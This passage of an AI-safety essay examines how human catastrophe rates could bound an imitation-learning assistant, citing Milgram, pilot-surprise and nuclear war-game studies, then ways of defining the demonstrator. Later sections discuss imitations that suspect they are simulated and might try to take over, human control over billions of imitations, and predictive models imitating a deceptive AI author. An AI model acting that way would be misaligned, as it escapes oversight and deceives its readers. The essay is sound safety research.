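Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence that survival provides. Survivors of a dangerous world tend to see fewer disasters than really threatened them, but a long line of survivors is much more likely in a safe world. He argues that the two effects cancel.

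Suppose Jack belongs to the 100th generation on a planet where each eruption leaves the population a one-in-ten chance of survival, and he finds traces of nine eruptions. If the chance of an eruption were one in two per generation, survivors would typically find about nine. If it were one in 11, they would typically find about one. Among survivors, finding nine is therefore about 200,000 times as likely in the more dangerous world. But a population there would last 100 generations only about once in 10^26 tries, compared with about once in 5,000 in the safer world. This favors the safer world by a factor of about 10^22, which far outweighs the 200,000, so Jack should believe the frequency he sees, about one eruption in 11 generations.

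Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. If she learns that Earth has gone many generations without a fatal eruption, she can treat this as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she does, and also that he is Jack, but Thomas sees no reason to think this extra fact is evidence about volcanoes. In the extreme case where every eruption is fatal, Jack's evidence is like seeing a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row, which is a good reason to think that heads is unlikely.

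The reply depends on matching one's beliefs to known chances, and Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about when people should do this if the outcome affects how many observers exist. He thinks people shouldn't have to settle that question before reasoning about coins in the ordinary way. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier critique, found that the original argument works only if there are very many inhabited planets and one makes a particular choice about which observers to count oneself among. Bostrom himself has argued against trusting conclusions that change with that choice. Thomas's position is more convincing, mainly because Jack and Jill have the same information about Earth, so it would be odd for them to disagree.

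If he is right, the rule of three applies to extinction too. He takes humanity to be 200,000 years old, which gives an upper limit of about one extinction per 67,000 years. Almost none of those years contained anyone able to destroy humanity, so this is a limit on the risk from natural events such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Counting only the years since 1949, the limit is about 4% a year.

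If Ćirković and colleagues are right, even those limits don't hold, and neither do any of the numerical limits in the table. Researchers would have to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on survival, just as astronomers can count dangerous asteroids with telescopes instead of looking for craters. For catastrophes caused by people, that means studying near misses, disasters that left survivors, and how individuals behave when the stakes are high. Ćirković and colleagues themselves thought that deep history provides little evidence about disasters that humans cause.

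Neither view changes the row for total control, where n is still zero. A person who conquered the world and let everyone live would leave plenty of witnesses, so the anthropic shadow could not explain why there is no record of such a person.

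## Experiments on people in unfamiliar high-stakes situations

No one has ever had total control over humanity, but experimenters can put people in smaller situations that are new to them and record what they do. The results show how often people do something harmful in those situations and whether anyone could have predicted it. Predictions matter because a company that can't measure how its administrator would behave in a strange emergency may have to ask her, or an expert, what she would do.

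### The forecast and the result

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports on 40 men whom Stanley Milgram recruited around New Haven for what he told them was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher". The "learner" was an accountant trained for the part, whom the experimenter strapped into a chair in the next room. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher was told to press the next of 30 switches on a machine, labeled from 15 volts to 450. The learner received no shocks, but he pounded on the wall at 300 volts and fell silent after 315. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." The teacher could in fact leave at any time and keep his $4.50.

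All 40 men went to at least 300 volts, and 26 of them (65%) went to 450. Many sweated, trembled and dug their nails into their skin while they did it.

Before Milgram's obedience experiment, fourteen Yale psychology students read a detailed description of it and predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would continue to the highest shock. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reports that a group of 40 psychiatrists predicted 0.125% for a version in which the learner demands to be let out at 150 volts. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* gives the result as 25 out of 40 people, or 62.5%, which is 500 times the psychiatrists' forecast.

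If a company had used the psychiatrists' figure as the human rate r for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, it would have calculated a limit of 1.25% on the system's rate, but the real r would have given no limit.

Blass points out that later forecasters did better. When the psychologist Don Mixon read people the procedure from Milgram's own paper, women predicted on average that 34% would obey fully and men predicted 44%. Nobody expected complete obedience when Mixon's description made clear that the learner was in danger, but 90% did when it played down the signs of harm. He concluded that inaccurate forecasters had imagined a more dangerous situation than the teachers thought they were in. The experimenter had assured the teachers that the shocks would cause no permanent damage.

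This explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. Milgram says that people who watched the sessions through one-way mirrors still underestimated how far the teachers would go, even though they knew every detail. Even if Mixon is entirely right, the company would struggle to get a good forecast of what its administrator would do in an emergency. It would have to describe the emergency as it will look to her at the time, including any false reassurance she receives, and it is unlikely to know that in advance.

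Knowing about Milgram's obedience experiments doesn't seem to make people much more likely to stop. In a 1982 study by Shelton that Blass describes, 24 people read a detailed summary of Milgram's work and then supervised a teacher in a similar experiment. The teacher, an actor, grew anxious, complained of stomach pains and begged to stop. Twenty-two of the 24 kept ordering the teacher to continue the shocks up to 450 volts.

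### How far the rate moves

The 65% figure comes from one version of the experiment. Milgram ran many others and described 18 of them in his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974). According to Scientific American, almost everyone went to 450 volts in a pilot version where the learner made no sound, but only 40% did when participants sat in the same room as the learner.

| What differed | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
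|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant did another task | 37 of 40 |
| The learner pounded on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| The learner was in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue | 0 of 20 |

The participants came from much the same population, so differences in character can't explain why obedience ranged from over 90% to zero. In the variation with zero obedience, most people stopped when one of two experimenters told them to. All 20 refused, but that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true obedience rate as high as 14%.

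Nearly identical versions of the experiment also produced different results in different laboratories. Blass found obedience rates from 28% in an Australian study to 91% in an American study of 57 women, and no trend between 1963 and 1985. Women and men obeyed about equally in nine of the ten comparisons he lists.

Ethics rules now prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's full procedure. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) stopped at 150 volts because about four-fifths of the people who went past that point in Milgram's experiments continued to the end. Burger screened out volunteers who might find the session too stressful and told everyone three times that they could leave and keep their payment. Even so, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to go on after the learner's first demand to be released. The figure in Milgram's comparable version was 82.5%, but with samples this small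 the difference could be due to chance.

A newer Polish experiment also found high obedience. Petrova (2026) reports in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* that Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues tested 80 people and stopped at the tenth switch, which 88% reached when a woman gave the orders and 90% when a man did. The title of a 2025 paper from the same university gives another finding, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. Milgram's "teacher" only tested the learner, and people who have actually taught someone seem less willing to shock them.

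Burger's and Grzyb's experiments support the claim that most people will still begin giving electric shocks when ordered to, but they can't show how many would now continue to the highest voltage.

### Whether the teachers believed in the shocks

If most of the teachers saw through the deception, Milgram measured how willing people are to play along with a professor, which is much less alarming.

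*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* concludes from an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, that skepticism inflated obedience. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz also found skepticism when they listened to 91 interviews held after the sessions. Most participants doubted anyone had been seriously harmed, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

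Someone who has just given a screaming man 450 volts has a strong motive to say he never believed the shocks were real. Milgram sent participants in the various versions a questionnaire some time afterward, and 658 returned it. Of the 369 who said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, 139 (38%) had gone to the end, compared with 52% of everyone else. If some obedient participants falsely claimed disbelief, the true rate among believers was higher than 38%. If they were telling the truth, disbelief raised the overall rate somewhat, but the rate among believers was still about 300 times the psychiatrists' forecast. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, also argue that disbelief can't easily explain the behavior in Milgram's experiments and their many replications, or what participants said about the experience.

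Participants who believed that the shocks hurt didn't necessarily believe that they could kill. The experiments therefore show that many people will cause severe pain when someone in charge tells them it is safe, but not how many would knowingly kill a stranger on request. This may matter less than it seems for a catastrophe rate, because people can cause a catastrophe while believing that what they're doing is safe. The sociologist V. Lee Hamilton, whom Blass quotes, compared Milgram's teachers to employees who make an unsafe product and assume that their company wouldn't endanger its customers. Our administrator could likewise destroy the last copy of the database because a manager told her there was another one.

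The recordings also raise doubts about the word "obedience". David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 sessions against the five steps that teachers had to follow for each shock (Petrova, 2026, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*). None of the fully obedient teachers followed the steps throughout. They broke the rules in 48% of their shock sequences, most often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it. Teachers who eventually quit broke the rules in 31% of the sequences they completed. It isn't clear from the tapes whether the obedient teachers were panicking, hurrying to get it over with or not taking it seriously. These dispositions would lead to different behavior in the next situation, but a model couldn't learn to distinguish them from switch presses alone.

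### Imagined mice and real mice

Milgram's forecasters predicted other people's behavior. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets, 2018) compared what people said they would do themselves with what others did when they thought the choice was real.

An experiment at Ghent University used a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. About 200 students saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They were told that a machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock unless they pressed a button within 20 seconds to send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. About 80 other students only read a description of the situation.

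Of the students who imagined the choice, 34% said they would do nothing and let the five mice be shocked, while 16% of those facing actual mice did nothing. The students had answered standard trolley problems beforehand, and their answers predicted how uncomfortable and doubtful they felt about the decision, but not whether they pressed the button.

Andrew Colman, Natalie Gold and Briony Pulford replied that the standard trolley problems are about killing people, so the failure to predict might come from the difference between people and mice rather than between imagined and real choices. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene objected that researchers use trolley problems to study how people think about moral conflicts, not to forecast behavior. Both points are fair, but neither makes the questionnaires useful to someone who wants a forecast. It's also hard to predict who will press a button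 when 84% of people press it, so the result is weak evidence that stated views never predict actions.

The comparison between the imagined and real versions of the mouse problem is more relevant here, and the error was modest, a factor of about two compared with 500 for Milgram's psychiatrists. The error also doesn't fit the simple explanation that people describe themselves as nicer than they are. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues did find that pattern in *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), where people were more willing to let someone else receive painful shocks in exchange for money when the money and the shocks were real. A company therefore can't correct the administrator's account of herself by applying a standard factor, because it wouldn't know which way to adjust.

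### Pilots who weren't expecting it

The participants who played the teacher in Milgram's experiments had no training for the situation they faced, whereas airline pilots practice emergencies throughout their careers, usually in simulators and usually knowing what is about to go wrong.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots on emergencies they practiced regularly, such as an engine failure on takeoff and an aerodynamic stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilots responded promptly and in similar ways when the emergencies came in the form used in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

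Annemarie Landman and colleagues had twenty airline pilots recover from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they didn't (*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, 2017). The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

The expected stall and the surprising one differed in what the pilot had been doing and thinking just before, not in anything about the airplane. A policy depends on the whole history, so these count as different situations even though a logbook might list both as "stall". If a company trains its assistant on recovery drills that the administrator knew were coming, the assistant will learn how she behaves in drills. That would be good if the drills show her at her best and the assistant behaves the same way in real emergencies, but the drill data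 don't establish that it would.

A professional can fail completely when surprised. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose and kept it mostly raised as the plane stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Both the loss of airspeed readings and the stall were known emergencies with published procedures.

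Training can reduce the problem. In a 2018 experiment, Landman and colleagues gave ten pilots varied and unpredictable practice with control problems, and gave another ten the same problems in a predictable order. The first group used what they had learned more often in a surprise test afterward. How often people fail in surprising situations therefore depends partly on their training, and a company could lower the rate by choosing a demonstrator who has had the right kind of practice, although someone would still have to know roughly what kind of trouble to practice for.

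### Whether to use nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers have to rely on games and surveys to study the gravest decisions that people can already make.

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified records of 26 Cold War games in which American officials, officers and other experts played out international crises. The players were mostly unwilling to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Fear of retaliation can't explain their restraint against those opponents, and Pauly thinks players also worried about setting a precedent and about their country's reputation.

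Surveyed citizens seem far more willing to use nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how to destroy a hypothetical laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, about one in five respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Even more said they would approve of a nuclear strike if the government had already carried it out.

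In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a war that Iran had started by attacking an American ship. The United States could invade and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48% when it would kill two million. Nearly 60% would have approved of the bombing in each case.

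Experts may be more careful than the public and so make better demonstrators, but these studies can't establish that, because they differed in almost everything else as well. The surveys offered two options and stated the consequences as facts, while the players could negotiate, threaten, delay or do something nobody had planned for. Players argued with colleagues for hours or days with their professional reputations at stake, while survey respondents answered alone in a few minutes, knowing their answers wouldn't affect anyone. In both surveys the enemy couldn't strike back with nuclear weapons, and the researchers had designed the stories to make a nuclear strike look attractive, to test whether people would rule it out on principle. It is also easier to approve of a decision that a president has already made than to make it.

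Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells, in *Still Taboo?* (2021), found that Americans were less willing to support a nuclear strike after reading more vivid information about its effects. Because support varies with conditions like this, the surveys can't give a single rate at which ordinary people would choose a nuclear strike, just as Milgram's work doesn't give a single rate of obedience.

Experts do not always show restraint either. In 1983 the US government ran a war game called Proud Prophet, in which the secretary of defense secretly took part and the players followed actual American strategy. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, the game ended in a nuclear war that killed half a billion people in its opening exchanges. Careful people following a war plan can take a series of reasonable steps and reach an outcome that none of them would have chosen directly.

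All of the players knew that no one would die. That could have made them more reckless than real leaders, or more restrained, if they mainly wanted to look responsible in front of their superiors. Real crises aren't much help in deciding which, because there have been so few of them. (Researchers have also given such games to language models and compared their choices with people's, but those comparisons are about the imitator and not the human.)

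### Power assigned by lot

The record of rulers who begin mass killings doesn't show whether power made them dangerous or they were already dangerous when they sought it. Experimenters can separate these explanations by assigning power at random, but only in small amounts.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues had participants assigned as leaders decide how much real money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could choose payments that increased their own share but reduced the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers and payment options each leader had. In the first study, with 478 people, leaders with more followers or more options made more of these selfish choices.

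The second study, with 240 people, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored higher on honesty were less corrupt at first, but this didn't protect them from the corrupting effect of having more power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone, so neither power nor personal traits alone fully explains it.

Participants were randomly assigned more or less power, so selfish people seeking power can't explain these results. The results are some evidence that people who weren't already dangerous can become dangerous in office. If this were also true at larger scales, screening an administrator for honesty would lower her copy's risk at first, but less reliably once the copy had been in charge for a while.

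But the stakes were too small to estimate from this study how many people would order a massacre. Taking extra money from three strangers in a laboratory is legal, and the researchers had offered it as an option. Someone might keep an extra ten dollars without hesitation and still be unable to hurt anyone. The study supports the direction of the effect for modest amounts of power, but it didn't measure how large the effect would be for someone in control of an army or a country.

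### Staging emergencies for one administrator

A company could test its own administrator instead of relying on experiments with strangers. It could build a copy of its server system, stage an attack on the copy without warning her, and record what she does. This would give much better evidence than asking her what she would do, and it is probably worth doing for emergencies the company can foresee.

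She can only be surprised a few times, though. After the second fake attack, she will start to suspect that real ones are fake too. If she behaves differently when she thinks nothing is at stake, as Milgram's doubters may have done, her later responses will mix two kinds of behavior that the company can't tell apart from the log. By the rule of three, showing that she would destroy the database in fewer than 1% of such attacks takes about 300 trials in which she never destroys it. The company could instead surprise 300 different administrators once each, but that would put an upper limit only on the group's average rate, and the company would still know little about the woman it plans to copy.

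Even 1% is a very high rate for a catastrophe. Milgram could learn a lot from 40 people because 26 of them gave the maximum shock, which hardly anyone had expected. If the true rate had been one in 10,000, he would almost certainly have seen no one do it.

Someone also had to imagine each of these situations. Milgram invented the shock machine and the game designers invented the crises, so a human could understand each situation in an afternoon and respond to it at human speed. The company can likewise stage only events that someone has already thought of, such as a flood or a ransomware attack.

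## Ways to define the demonstrator for new situations and superhuman tasks

A company can stage a ransomware attack for its administrator, but it can't easily put her in a situation that only software could be in. Suppose the company runs 5,000 copies of the assistant, each working 100 times as fast as she does. One copy reads in a support ticket that it is a program trained to imitate her, and it finds supporting evidence in the logs, where it is typing 20,000 commands a day. If the copy is supposed to do what she would do next, the company needs to define "what she would do" for this situation. Researchers have proposed several definitions.

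### A policy for every possible history

Cohen and colleagues (2022) assume that the administrator has a policy for every finite history, including the one where the ticket arrives. There is therefore always an answer to what she would do, but the definition gives no way to find it.

Every model of the demonstrator in that paper assumes that she is choosing the next action herself. This is only a mathematical convenience, but it affects how the assistant should respond to the ticket telling it that it is a program. The assistant has to predict what a woman at her keyboard would type if she read the same message about herself. She would probably take it for a joke or an attack and ignore it. The assistant should then ignore it too, even though what it says about the assistant is true.

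It's also unclear which part of the world counts as the demonstrator. The administrator's decisions depend on things like what she had for lunch and who just phoned. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that human behavior isn't well defined without an environment, so a good predictor of people has to model their surroundings too. One model might predict what the administrator types, and another might predict what appears next in the command log. The two agree on all ten years of logs because she typed everything in them, but once the assistant takes over, the second model predicts the assistant's own output.

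If a system predicts its own output, anything it produces is a correct prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that this makes it very hard to guarantee anything about the system's behavior. The ticket could make this worse, because it is evidence that the next command will come from the assistant. The paper expresses hope that a model will learn to continue any text as if it had appeared in the ordinary course of events, whoever wrote it. Developers have a commercial reason to solve this problem, since a model that merely predicts itself is useless for almost everything.

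### Putting her at the controls

Christiano defines the demonstrator more concretely in *Against mimicry*, an essay about AIs that copy their users, published on the explanatory website Arbital. He imagines a person who operates the AI by remote control and produces outputs in exactly the same format as the AI's. She can have information that the AI lacks, but the AI uses only its own sensor readings to predict what she would do.

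This can go badly wrong if her extra information tells her when an action is safe. Suppose one alert in ten concerns a test server with nothing valuable on it, and a colleague always phones to tell her so. She wipes the server every time he phones and at no other time, so she never destroys live data. The assistant sees the alerts but can't hear the phone, so its best prediction is that she wipes the server 10% of the time. If it wipes the server for a random 10% of alerts, it matches her probabilities exactly, given what it can see, but nine in ten of its wipes destroy live data.

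The theorems about staying close to the human don't cover this case. If we look only at the alerts, the same command seems to have different effects depending on who typed it, so fairness fails even though nobody treats the assistant differently.

Remote control gives a fairly clear answer about the ticket. The administrator knows that she is a person and that the ticket is about the program she is operating, so she would probably carry on working. A copy that did the same wouldn't panic, but it would carry on as if it were the only one. For example, if the backup store started to fail, she might move a database to a spare disk. One person can do that safely, but if 5,000 copies move their databases to the same disk within seconds, they will fill it and some of the backups may be lost. To learn what she would do if she knew this, the company would have to let her operate 5,000 fast machines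 at once, which she can't do.

### A person who steps in

In 2019, Cohen proposed a system that would call in a real person when it was uncertain. The training data would come from a household of people who take turns at a computer, so that whoever is working is well rested. At each step, the system calculates how much it expects to learn from seeing the household's next action. If that amount is above a threshold, as it would be in a strange enough situation, the person at the computer acts as the demonstrator and chooses the action. Otherwise, the system acts on its own predictions.

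This rule limits the system's errors, but the limit is too loose for rare catastrophes. When the expected learning is below the threshold, the KL divergence from the true policy to the prediction is below the threshold divided by the weight on the true model. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 nats, and the true model, which has a weight of 5%, gives the administrator a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the database. If the probability is one in 95 under every other model, the overall prediction is one in 100. The expected learning from watching her is only about 0.0005 nats, which is below the threshold, so the system doesn't call her, and its chance of destroying the database is 10,000 times hers. The later paper's rule of taking the lowest probability avoids this as long as the true model is in the top set.

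Cohen suggested that imitations could write code, monitor computers and manage other imitations. Wei Dai asked whether the managers would know that their staff were imitations. If they did, they would probably suspect the same of themselves, and nothing in the training data would resemble that situation. He thought Cohen was assuming both that the system would still predict people correctly and that those people wouldn't panic or do something unsafe. Some of the managers might develop ambitions to take over the world.

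Cohen agreed that an accurate imitation would suspect it was running on a computer if real people would after seeing the same things. To test such worries, he asked what the real people do when the system calls them in, such as whether they wonder if they are real or try to take over the world. He thought well-adjusted people wouldn't end up killing everyone, however strange things got.

Cohen's test gives a reassuring result for the ticket. An administrator who has just walked to her desk has no doubt that she is real, and the copies can learn from whatever she does. But they learn how someone responds when she knows that the ticket isn't about her. The company can't call in anyone who has good reason to believe that she is a program. Copying a person without that belief may be safer, provided that the system keeps predicting her rather than someone in the copy's position.

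*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes how that switch might happen. Suppose a company makes its decisions by having a model simulate an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might work out from the questions that someone is using his answers to run a company, and conclude that he is in a simulation. The belief alone would be harmless, since some real people already hold it, but he might act on it to influence the outside world, and it isn't clear how he would react. The paper suggests giving the model only situations that could plausibly occur, which is difficult for a company whose 5,000 copies work at 100 times human speed.

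Cohen thought that real people could stay in control of as many as seven billion imitations, because people would need almost no resources to reward and punish them. He compared this to keeping power over a very large number of humans, a problem he thought history had shown to be solvable. Wei Dai doubted that any known solution was robust, and added that so much power might corrupt the real people in charge.

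### Memory and speed

The person who steps in has no memory of what the assistant did while she was away. If it has spent a week rebuilding a server, she has to work from its notes. Wei Dai described this demonstrator as a human trying to write a good program with amnesia between steps. Cohen accepted the description but said that a single step could be a large piece of the program, with comments to explain it. Even so, the demonstrator would probably make more mistakes this way than she did in the ten years the company has on record, so her catastrophe rate from those years may underestimate her rate in this job.

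The demonstrator remembers the steps she chose, so her behavior depends on which steps those were. Wei Dai suggested telling the system whether a person had chosen the previous action, and Cohen was willing to give it the whole record of who chose each action. That should improve the predictions, but it conflicts with the theorem Cohen and colleagues later proved about keeping unlikely events unlikely. The theorem requires fairness, which fails if she remembers only her own actions.

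The assistant can also have memory problems if it picks a model of the administrator separately at each step. It might act at one step as if last night's backup had worked and at the next as if it had failed. Cohen proposed keeping the same model for each unbroken run of the assistant's own actions. He admitted that the assistant's actions before and after a step chosen by a person could still be inconsistent with each other.

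Cohen made a larger concession after Wei Dai pointed out that fast imitations would take in more than real people have time to read. If an imitation reads a textbook and the system then asks someone who hasn't read it to act, her actions teach the imitation to behave as if it hadn't read the book either. Cohen withdrew his suggestion that imitations could learn new skills from textbooks. He still thought people could do the other jobs competently if they had time to review only the last hundred or so steps.

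The last hundred steps cover half a working day for the administrator, who types 200 commands a day, but less than two and a half minutes for each of the 5,000 copies. Together the copies type 100 million commands a day. If they call her once in every 100,000 commands, she gets 1,000 calls a day, five times the number of commands she normally types. If she spends ten minutes on one call, the other copies type about two million commands in the meantime.

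The company could avoid this by training the system until it is nearly certain about her and then running it without calls, an option Cohen also considered. But then nobody would show the copies what a person does when the ticket arrives.

### When the person called in is surprised too

Calling in the administrator produces a human decision even if she has never seen anything like the emergency, but the decision may be a bad one. Her usual error rate is a poor guide to how bad, because the system calls her mainly in unusual situations. The call also warns her that something unusual is happening. In the simulator experiments, pilots followed the recovery procedure better when they expected the stall, so she may do better after a call than if the emergency simply appeared on her screen. With this approach, the company would have a record of how she behaves when alerted.

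Her decision also becomes training data. After one such emergency, the models that predicted her response gain weight, and the system may be confident enough to handle the next one alone. The copies could then repeat her decision thousands of times before anyone knew whether it had worked, whereas a person often sees the result of a bad decision before she faces the same choice again. A company could reduce this danger by requiring several people to decide independently, or by making the copies wait for the result, though they can't always wait during an attack.

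### Treating a person and a program alike

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that without fairness, it's unclear what imitation accomplishes. Institutions often treat people and AI systems differently, sometimes for good reasons.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test made up of unsolved mathematics problems. Human mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary prose and check each other's by hand, but Epoch AI accepts an AI's proof only in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. When an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture about distances between points, the prose proof was 18 pages long, and a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. An AI that wrote mathematics exactly as a person does would fail the test even if its proof were correct.

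In that case the AI faces a stricter check than a person would, but in other cases the check could be weaker. Suppose the administrator emails her colleagues about once a week that she will delete some old backups that night unless anyone objects. They read the email, and sometimes one objects. The copies, working at 100 times her speed, would send 500,000 of these emails a week. Her colleagues would soon filter them out, but the copies would still treat silence as permission, because she does.

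The company could try to restore fairness by hiding who is acting, but this would often be dishonest. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues, for example, that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI would misrepresent how it came about. A more honest method is to collect data by remote control, with the administrator working through the assistant's account while the company records her. Everyone would know that either of them might be typing, so her colleagues would treat her commands as they treat the assistant's, and her error rate would reflect that. The method stops working when the copies run at full speed, because nobody would think that a person had typed 20,000 commands in a day.

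The demonstrator also knows who is acting, so the demonstrator's next action can depend on who took the earlier ones. When the administrator takes over a half-finished repair from the assistant, she might redo work that she would have trusted if it were her own. Or she might leave a strange setting alone because she assumes the assistant had a reason for it.

### The robot that could only copy failure

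So far the assistant has been able to do anything the administrator can. Christiano thinks the most serious problem with copying people is that machines and people have different abilities. In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as she does.

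| What the robot does | Chance of doing the same as the person | KL divergence from the person | How often the best judge can tell which one acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 nats | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% |

The figures in the table follow from Christiano's numbers if the robot's failures look exactly like the person's. By all three measures, the robot that always fails is the better imitation. But people would want a robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

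A cap on probability ratios doesn't help. The person fails once in 20 attempts, so a cap of 20 lets the robot fail every time, but no cap allows the slow stack, which the person never does. If a falling pile hurt someone, failing every time would raise the injury rate from one in 20 attempts to one in every attempt. Knowing the human's catastrophe rate is therefore not enough if the system can't reproduce the safe things she usually does.

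One solution is to compare only the results. If the company counts a slow stack and a fast stack as the same event, the robot can match the person's 95% success rate. But someone has to decide which differences matter. Taking seven extra seconds is harmless when the robot is stacking toy blocks, but could be disastrous when it is replacing a part while a reactor heats up.

Christiano considers asking a person to score how well each action reproduces the intended behavior and training the robot to get a high score. He calls this fallback to maximization sensible, and at the time he thought it was the only response anyone really understood. But it brings back some of the dangers that imitation was supposed to avoid.

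### Giving the demonstrator assistants

If a task is too hard for a person alone, the system can imitate a person helped by an AI. In Arbital's version, one AI handles a robot's basic movements while a person decides how to combine them, and a second AI learns from the person's decisions. The second AI can then help a person with a harder task, and so on. Christiano extended this idea to trees of assisted humans, in which a person answers a difficult question by splitting it into parts and giving them to assistants. Each assistant imitates a person with assistants of her own. In principle, the whole tree could do tasks that are far too hard for any one person.

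It's unclear whose catastrophe rate applies to such a tree. Suppose each person passes down ten smaller questions, through three levels, so that answering one question takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people or imitations of people. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a catastrophic error, which causes a catastrophe if it reaches the top. Each also has some chance of catching an error that comes up from below. If errors and catches are independent, the catastrophe rate for the whole tree is as follows.

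| Share of errors from below that each person catches | Catastrophes per million questions |
|---|---|
| None | 1,111 |
| 80% | 15 |
| 90% | 4 |
| 95% | 1.9 |

The people in all four trees are equally careful. If each person has ten assistants, they must catch more than 90% of the errors their assistants pass up, or the error rate keeps climbing as the tree gets deeper. If they catch only 80%, the rate roughly doubles with each new level. We can learn from the administrator's record how often she makes mistakes, but not how often she would notice mistakes made by a copy that shares her false beliefs.

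A company can measure the rate for a small arrangement by watching real administrators work with real assistants, but not for a deep tree, where imitations do almost all the work. Cohen objected that if the real person always sits at the top, the system never gets new examples of the work lower down, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager. He preferred to call people in wherever the system had most to learn.

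### When the likeliest author is an AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a different problem for systems that predict text. Someone who wants to see what an exceptional human would write might ask such a system for work better than people usually produce. The system would then predict the output of whatever most likely produced work that good, which might not be a human. For example, an extremely strong game of chess would almost certainly have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022.

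Suppose an AI wrote 1% of all documents, and that one in a million human documents contains a brilliant solution to some problem, as does one in a thousand AI documents. Then AI wrote about 91% of the documents with a brilliant solution. A system that learned these frequencies would mostly imitate an AI when asked for a brilliant solution. The odds can shift further toward AI when someone asks for even better work.

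The paper gives a small example in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, continued an essay called "The future of AI" and ended it with the statement that an AI writer had written the article. This is weak evidence, since further training might have made the model more inclined to describe itself as an AI.

An AI author is dangerous if it would try to deceive its readers. The system could predict such an author without having seen one, just as a human novelist could invent one. The system's predictions could do harm even if it were much less capable than the AI it was predicting. Human catastrophe rates would not apply in this case, because the system would be predicting the wrong demonstrator.

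Developers might make the system more likely to predict a human author by training it only on text from before AI writing was common, or by removing AI writing from newer data. They could also describe a world in which a disaster had stopped the production of computer chips. But if filtering misses some AI text, the system won't learn that authors are always human, and a person might still write what an AI persuaded them to write. Describing an unlikely world can also backfire, because if that world is less probable than a powerful AI faking the evidence for it, the system should predict the AI.

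The tree of assistants also has this problem, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is evidence that an AI wrote it. If the company feeds one prediction into the next to get more work done, that evidence accumulates. The company could instead run many separate predictions, but if each has an independent chance p of imitating a deceptive AI, it should expect one to do so after about 1/p runs.

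*Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that this approach might safely produce anything that some conceivable person or group of people could do. Asking for work beyond that practically guarantees that the system will predict an AI.

### Problems that no human had solved

AI systems now produce work that nobody had produced before. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Five models each made one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different setups brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts. Epoch AI reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, counting those by anyone, human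 or AI. Many came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

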